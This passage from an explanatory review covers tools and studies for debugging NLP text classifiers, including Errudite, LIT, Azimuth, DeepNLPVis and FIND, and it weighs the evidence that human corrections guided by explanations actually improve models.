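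Hedderich and colleagues made this kind of repair to a model that marks the names of people, places and organisations. Its F1 score was 0.93 on the news articles it was built for, but 0.61 on a more varied collection. Premise returned 190 patterns, and the researchers retrained the model on five sentences for each of the top 50. The F1 score rose to 0.67, compared with 0.62 after retraining on randomly chosen sentences. This comparison is essential because almost any additional training on the new collection could have helped. The result shows that the patterns led to useful training data, but not that each pattern identified a cause.

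The patterns in that study also had different origins. Tokens for brackets pointed to a difference in text preparation between the two collections. "Wall Street" and the possessive "'s" pointed to different rules about what counts as part of a name. "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" came from Bible passages in which annotators had not marked any names. The model may have been right there and the gold labels incomplete, so the fix is to label those passages or leave them out of the test.

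One group of news articles in Menon and Srivastava's paper includes a court ruling on an internet law, a regulator's claim to control internet phone calls, and a dispute over city broadband networks. "Internet regulation" describes all three well, but AG News allows only one topic per article, and these could reasonably be labeled either business or technology. If several new readers disagree about the right topic, more training examples are unlikely to help much, and the developer should reconsider the categories.

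## Inspection software, and whether explanations help people fix errors

Most of the methods described so far come from separate research projects, each with its own code. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Language Interpretability Tool* that adapting a new method from research code can take days. Inspection software combines several methods in one program, usually with a web browser interface. A developer loads a model and some labelled texts, selects a group of errors, looks at explanations and then tests a suspected cause.

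### Queries and rewrites in Errudite

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) argue in *Errudite* that sorting a small sample of errors by hand can lead to biased and incomplete conclusions. They also found substantial ambiguities in published error analyses. A category such as "mixed opinions" leaves each analyst to decide which reviews belong in it. In their program, also called Errudite, the developer defines a group of texts with a query, which is applied to all the validation texts instead of a sample. The developer can then change the texts with a rule and run the model on the new versions.

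Suppose a developer suspects that the word "slow" causes errors in a sentiment classifier. The steps would be:

1. Write a query for reviews that contain "slow". It returns 60 reviews, 24 of them wrongly classified as negative.
2. Compare the error rate, 40%, with the rate for all other reviews.
3. Write a rule that replaces "slow" with "gentle", and apply it to all 60 reviews.
4. Count how many of the 24 wrong predictions change.

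If 18 of them change, "slow" was decisive in most of these errors, but if only three do, the developer should look for another cause. Another developer who runs the same query gets the same 60 reviews, so the two can argue about the cause without first agreeing on which errors they mean.

Queries work well for properties that a program can recognise, such as a word, the length of a text or the predicted label. Sarcasm has no such marker, so someone would have to tag sarcastic reviews by hand.

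### The Language Interpretability Tool

The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), which Google researchers released in 2020, works with any model that can run from Python. To load a classifier, the developer writes a short script that reads the texts and gold labels, returns the model's predictions, and describes the model's inputs and outputs. This description determines which panels appear. For example, if the model returns its internal vectors, LIT displays a map with similar texts close together.

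Tenney and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences, which they suspected of handling negation badly:

1. They searched the data for "not" and found 56 sentences.
2. They looked at the accuracy for that selection, and BERT had classified all 56 correctly.
3. They opened one negative sentence, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The word attributions suggested that "not" and "ultimate" mattered most.
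4. They edited it. Without "not", the prediction became strongly positive. With "worst" in place of "ultimate", it became mildly positive.

BERT responded sensibly to both edits, so the suspected fault did not appear. But even 56 correct predictions out of 56 are compatible with a true error rate of about 5%. More importantly, the 56 sentences may not include the difficult cases, such as the negations at the end of a sentence that BERT mostly failed in the CheckList tests. Selecting existing texts can't show how a model handles texts that the dataset lacks.

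Another case did reveal a fault, in a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers selected sentences about occupations in which fewer than 25% of workers are women, then split the results by the pronoun's gender. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model was right 83% of the time for male pronouns and 37.5% for female ones. Comparing the two groups was more informative than any explanation of a single error.

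LIT can also retrieve the training texts that the model represents most similarly to a given text. The researchers tried this on a garbled summary that said the cricketer Alastair Cook was "replaces as captain by former captain". The 25 nearest training examples contained "captain" 34 times and "former" 16 times, which the researchers took as a sign that the training data had led to the error. This is weak evidence, because news stories similar to one about a cricket captain would mention captains anyway.

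The accuracy figures update whenever the developer selects different texts, and the developer can save a selection as a named slice. A developer can easily look at a hundred groups in an afternoon, so confirming findings on held-out data matters here too. The 2020 version could display about 10,000 examples, so developers with larger datasets had to work with a sample.

### Azimuth

Azimuth, from the software company ServiceNow, supports only text classification. Its entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists robustness tests, a search for texts with similar meanings, and maps of the words that influenced each prediction. A developer names the dataset and model in a configuration file, and Azimuth runs a set of analyses before the interface opens.

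The program attaches some results to individual texts as "smart tags" for properties such as unusual length or sentence structure. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of azimuth*, a developer can go from the confusion matrix to a list of the texts counted in it. The developer can then give a text a "proposed action", a note on what to do about it, and export these notes for whoever maintains the dataset.

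Azimuth also produces warnings about the dataset and a table of overlapping classes, and can do some of its analysis without a model. This helps find errors that come from the labels. If a news dataset has business and technology articles that readers can't reliably tell apart, a developer may notice the overlap before examining attributions. As with categories assigned by hand, the developer needs to check whether the tags are less common among correct predictions.

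### DeepNLPVis

DeepNLPVis, by Li and colleagues, whose survey of developers opened this subject, needs the most access to the model. It adds random noise to the model's internal representation of each word, one layer at a time, and measures how much the prediction changes. This gives each word a contribution at each layer, which the interface draws as a line that thickens as the word gains influence and changes colour when the word starts to favour a different class. The calculation is slow, so the program runs it for the whole training set in advance.

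An expert who helped design the tool used it on a BERT classifier trained on 67,349 film-review sentences and phrases. He selected all the misclassified training texts and looked at the words that contributed most. "Superficial" counted as negative until the last layer, where it turned positive. The training data labeled "a superficial way" positive and "the superficial way" negative, so he corrected the conflict.

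He also noticed that "dvd" counted as strongly negative, although the word expresses no opinion. It appeared in 39 negative training texts and 14 positive ones. In a positive sentence that BERT had labelled negative, the display showed that "dvd" influenced the final prediction, so he deleted the word from all 53 texts. Altogether, he corrected two labels and removed two words. After retraining, BERT correctly classified eight texts it had previously misclassified.

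This example goes from finding an error to repairing it, but the evidence for the repair is weak. The display covers training texts, so the eight corrected texts seem to come from the data he had just edited. The paper doesn't report accuracy on new texts for this change alone.

The expert then added a small trainable module to BERT's last four layers, because words such as "love" and "bad" contributed little in the last layers. Accuracy rose from 93.23% to 93.92%. The paper describes this as test accuracy, but the percentages correspond to whole numbers of sentences (813 and 819) in the 872-sentence validation set, and not in the 1,821-sentence test set. The improvement therefore seems to be six sentences, which could easily be due to chance, and the paper does not compare the module with one added without the tool's help.

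In interviews, five experts praised DeepNLPVis and took about 25 minutes on average to learn it. They had advised on its design, so their approval is less informative than that of strangers would be. They also named several limitations. For example, they wanted the tool to help refine the model after they found a problem, so that they wouldn't have to change the model's design by hand.

### What still works in 2026

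| Tool | Input | Main methods | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errudite | Validation texts and a model | Queries, rewriting rules | Last code change July 2021, as of March 2025 |
| LIT | Any model that runs from Python, with a dataset | Word attributions, edits, similar texts, accuracy by group, comparison of models | Version 1.3.1, December 2024; still the latest in July 2026 |
| Azimuth | A text classification dataset, usually with a classifier | Dataset warnings, smart tags, robustness tests, word attributions | Version 2.8.0, released before February 2024 |
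| DeepNLPVis | Training texts and a classifier's internal layers | Word contributions by layer, phrases, conflicting words | Research prototype from 2022; current status unclear |

LIT is the easiest inspection tool to recommend. PAIR, the Google group behind it, describes it on the code page *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* as under active development, although more than a year and a half passed without a new version. PAIR changed the name because the tool now also handles images and tables. Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024) includes examples for debugging LLM prompts, which matters to developers who classify texts by prompting.

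The other tools may take considerable work to run. Ecosyste.ms records no change to Errudite's code after 22 July 2021. Azimuth requires Python 3.9 and specific versions of several machine-learning libraries, so a model that depends on newer versions may not load. Azimuth's index entry listed 51 open issues. Writing a short script that reproduces a single feature, such as queries or rewrites, may be quicker.

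### Showing explanations and collecting corrections

DeepNLPVis left its users to decide how to repair the model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, survey methods that include the repair. They describe a loop of three steps:

1. Show people explanations of the model or its predictions.
2. Collect their corrections.
3. Use the corrections to change the model, then repeat if necessary.

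In one early experiment, crowd workers helped improve a classifier of newsgroup posts whose training data contained many words that predicted the topic only by accident. The workers saw ten predictions, along with the words that the attribution method LIME ranked as important, and marked the words that should not have mattered. The researchers removed these words from the training data and retrained the classifier. After each of three rounds, the classifier did better on texts from other sources.

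People can correct other things besides words. In some studies, they checked the labels of influential training examples or adjusted the weights of words on a bar chart. In one study of hate speech, they wrote out the reasoning the model should have followed, for instance that when a hateful word directly follows "dumb", both words should count for more. Such corrections contain more information but require more skill.

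Developers can use the corrections in three ways. They can change the model's weights directly, which is fast but only works if people can interpret the weights. They can change the training data, which works with any model they can retrain. Or they can change the training process, for example by penalising the model when its attributions contradict the corrections. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study that tested which approach suits which task or model.

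### How fixing one error can cause another

One of the surveyed studies changed the weight of a word by 20% each time a user corrected it. A similar rule applied to the constructed classifier shows the danger of working on one error at a time. A user who sees the attributions for "Slow start, but a superb ending" complains that "slow" counts for too much. Each complaint reduces the weight of "slow" by 20%, while "superb" stays at +1.2:

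| Complaints | Weight of "slow" | Logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | −0.80 | Negative |
| 1 | −1.60 | −0.40 | Negative |
| 2 | −1.28 | −0.08 | Negative |
| 3 | −1.02 | +0.18 | Positive |

After three complaints, the prediction is correct. But suppose another review reads "A slow film with superb music" and has a negative gold label. It contains the same two weighted words, so its logit also rises from −0.80 to +0.18, and a correct prediction becomes wrong. The classifier gives both reviews the same score, so no weights for "slow" and "superb" can classify both correctly.

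The user saw a faithful explanation, identified the word behind the error and corrected the prediction, but the classifier is no more accurate on the two reviews than before. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that local improvements can add up to worse overall performance. They recommend showing users how each change affects all the predictions at once and letting them undo it.

### Disabling features with FIND

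In FIND, which Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni introduced in 2020, people judge what a network has learned instead of its individual predictions. It works mainly with convolutional networks, an older design that detects short word patterns. People see a word cloud for each learned feature and say whether the feature is relevant to the task. The developer then disables the features they judge irrelevant and retrains the network with the rest. Several crowd workers judged each feature, which reduces the effect of one careless answer. SHIFT takes the same approach with features from a sparse autoencoder.

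According to the survey, FIND worked better on major faults, such as gender bias in a detector of abusive language, than on subtle ones, such as when a sentiment classifier trained on reviews of one type of product does worse on another. A word cloud of "she", "her" and "woman" is obviously suspicious in an abuse detector, but a cloud of words about kitchen knives looks reasonable in a sentiment classifier trained on kitchen products, even if "sharp" means something different in reviews of televisions.

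Disabling features also cannot add knowledge that the network lacks. If no feature responds to "but", disabling other features will not create one. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni consider adding new knowledge harder than confirming or removing what a model has already learned.

### Feeling informed without finding the fault

When researchers report that explanations help people, they may mean that people feel they understand the model, that people find what is wrong with it, or that people's changes improve its performance on new data. The constructed example shows that a person can feel they understand the model and find its fault without improving its performance on new data. People can also feel they understand the model and still miss the fault.

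Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite a 2020 study in which some data scientists trusted explanations they did not fully understand, because the tools were widely used and the charts looked appealing. In a 2016 study, more detailed explanations led people to rely on a system too much and agree with its wrong predictions. A 2018 study found that showing people all of a model's internal workings made them worse at noticing its flaws, probably because there was too much to take in. Some of the evidence on people in their survey comes from outside language processing, so these effects may be larger or smaller for text classifiers.

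The form of the explanation matters too. In a 2009 study of email sorting, users found rules and keywords easier to understand than similar training examples. Similarly, in the small test with planted cues in film reviews, graduate students found far more of the cues when they could see which words mattered in the training reviews. The second test is more informative because it measured whether students found the cues rather than whether they felt they understood.

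Explanations can lower trust. In a 2020 study of text classifiers, explanations of a poor model reduced people's trust by exposing its weaknesses, and being able to correct the model restored some of that trust. Another 2020 study found that giving feedback lowered trust, whether or not the model improved. These results conflict. Lower trust in a bad classifier is a good result only if people still trust a good one, and neither study's measure of trust shows whether people had found the right fault.

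### How error patterns affect the choice of a classifier

In *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2022), Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto measured what people felt and what they decided in the same experiments. They used two classifiers of film reviews, with accuracies of 87% and 89%. The researchers noticed that the more accurate one often treated "recommend" and "women" as strong evidence for a negative review, whatever the context.

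Crowd workers saw each classifier's accuracy and four of its predictions, with LIME highlighting the important words. For some participants, the more accurate classifier treated "recommend" as negative in all four reviews. Others saw equally odd highlights, but on a different word each time. Depending on the group, the predictions were all correct, all wrong or half correct.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Effect of the repeated error on the decision | Effect on felt understanding |
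|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 289 | Say whether they would recommend the 89% classifier | Less willing to recommend it | None detected |
| 2 | 277 | Choose between the two classifiers | Fewer chose the 89% classifier | None detected |
| 3 | 57 | Choose, with "women" as the misused word | Not tested, because everyone saw it | Not tested |

In the first two experiments, the repeated error changed people's decisions but not how well they felt they understood the classifiers, so a questionnaire about understanding would have missed the effect. The error also had no clear effect on their trust or on how useful they found the explanations. Participants who had seen the repeated error were more likely to mention the highlighted words when giving reasons for their decisions, which suggests that many of them had noticed the error.

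The effects were small. In the first experiment, the repeated error accounted for about 3% of the variation in willingness to recommend the classifier, while the correctness of the example predictions accounted for about 22%. In the second, the repeated error accounted for about 6% of the variation in choices, and the correctness of the examples made no detectable difference. People may find it easier to judge odd highlights when they can compare them with another classifier's.

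The task was also easier than finding a fault in practice. The researchers had already found the errors and picked the examples by hand, so participants saw the same mistake four times in a row. Someone looking at random predictions might see it once in fifty. The analysis excluded participants who described themselves as experts in machine learning, so the results may not apply to developers.

It is also unclear whether the people who rejected the classifier that was more accurate on the test reviews chose well. "Recommend" may be a fairly good sign of a negative review in the training data, where many reviewers presumably wrote that they could not recommend the film. The more accurate classifier would be the worse choice for a company whose customers often write "I recommend this", but the study did not test either classifier on such reviews.

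An earlier experiment with pictures had a clearer result. The researchers who created LIME deliberately trained a classifier to identify wolves by the snow in the background. When people saw explanations that highlighted the snow, they noticed the problem and gave it as their reason for distrusting the classifier. Snow is easy to see and obviously not part of a wolf, but most suspicious words in a text have some legitimate use, so it is harder to tell from a highlight whether the model is wrong to rely on them.

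### Whether the repaired model does better

Of the 15 studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey, 13 were about classifying single texts. Ten involved real participants, and four used simulated ones. In one simulation, the researchers reversed 10% of the training labels, then had a program supply the original label whenever an explanation pointed to a suspicious example. This tests whether the explanation ranks bad labels near the top, but a real person might overlook a wrong label or change a correct one.

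Most of the models were simple. Only two of the 15 studies used pretrained language models such as BERT, and all used English. The faults were often simple too, and the survey repeats other researchers' criticism that many could be removed by deleting punctuation or names before training, without explanations or human judgement. In one study, feedback produced only minor improvements when the classifier was already reasonably good.

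An improvement after debugging also does not prove that the explanations caused it. People who spend an hour correcting explanations could have spent it labelling more texts, which usually improves a classifier too. A fair experiment would give two groups the same amount of time, have one correct explanations and the other label texts, and compare the resulting classifiers on new data. At least two of the surveyed studies made this kind of comparison. One held people's time constant and compared the improvement, and the other compared the time needed for a similar improvement. But none of the 15 studies measured all the resources needed to produce the explanations, collect the corrections and retrain the model.

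Studies with people are expensive to repeat, which makes explanation methods hard to compare. Schlegel and colleagues note that each new method would need a new round of participants, whereas a benchmark can score a new classifier automatically. They suggest training a program to predict how people would judge an explanation. Such a program could learn which explanations people find convincing, but to be useful for debugging it would have to learn which ones lead to better repairs. Someone would first have to run many experiments that measure a classifier's accuracy on new texts after people repair it.

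Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni advise developers to combine the judgements of several people and to let those people check their corrections before the model changes. They also consider it safer to ask colleagues who know the subject than end users, who may lose trust when they see a faulty model's explanations. A hospital debugging a classifier of medical records, for example, would ask its doctors, because a developer may not know whether a highlighted drug name is a reasonable clue.
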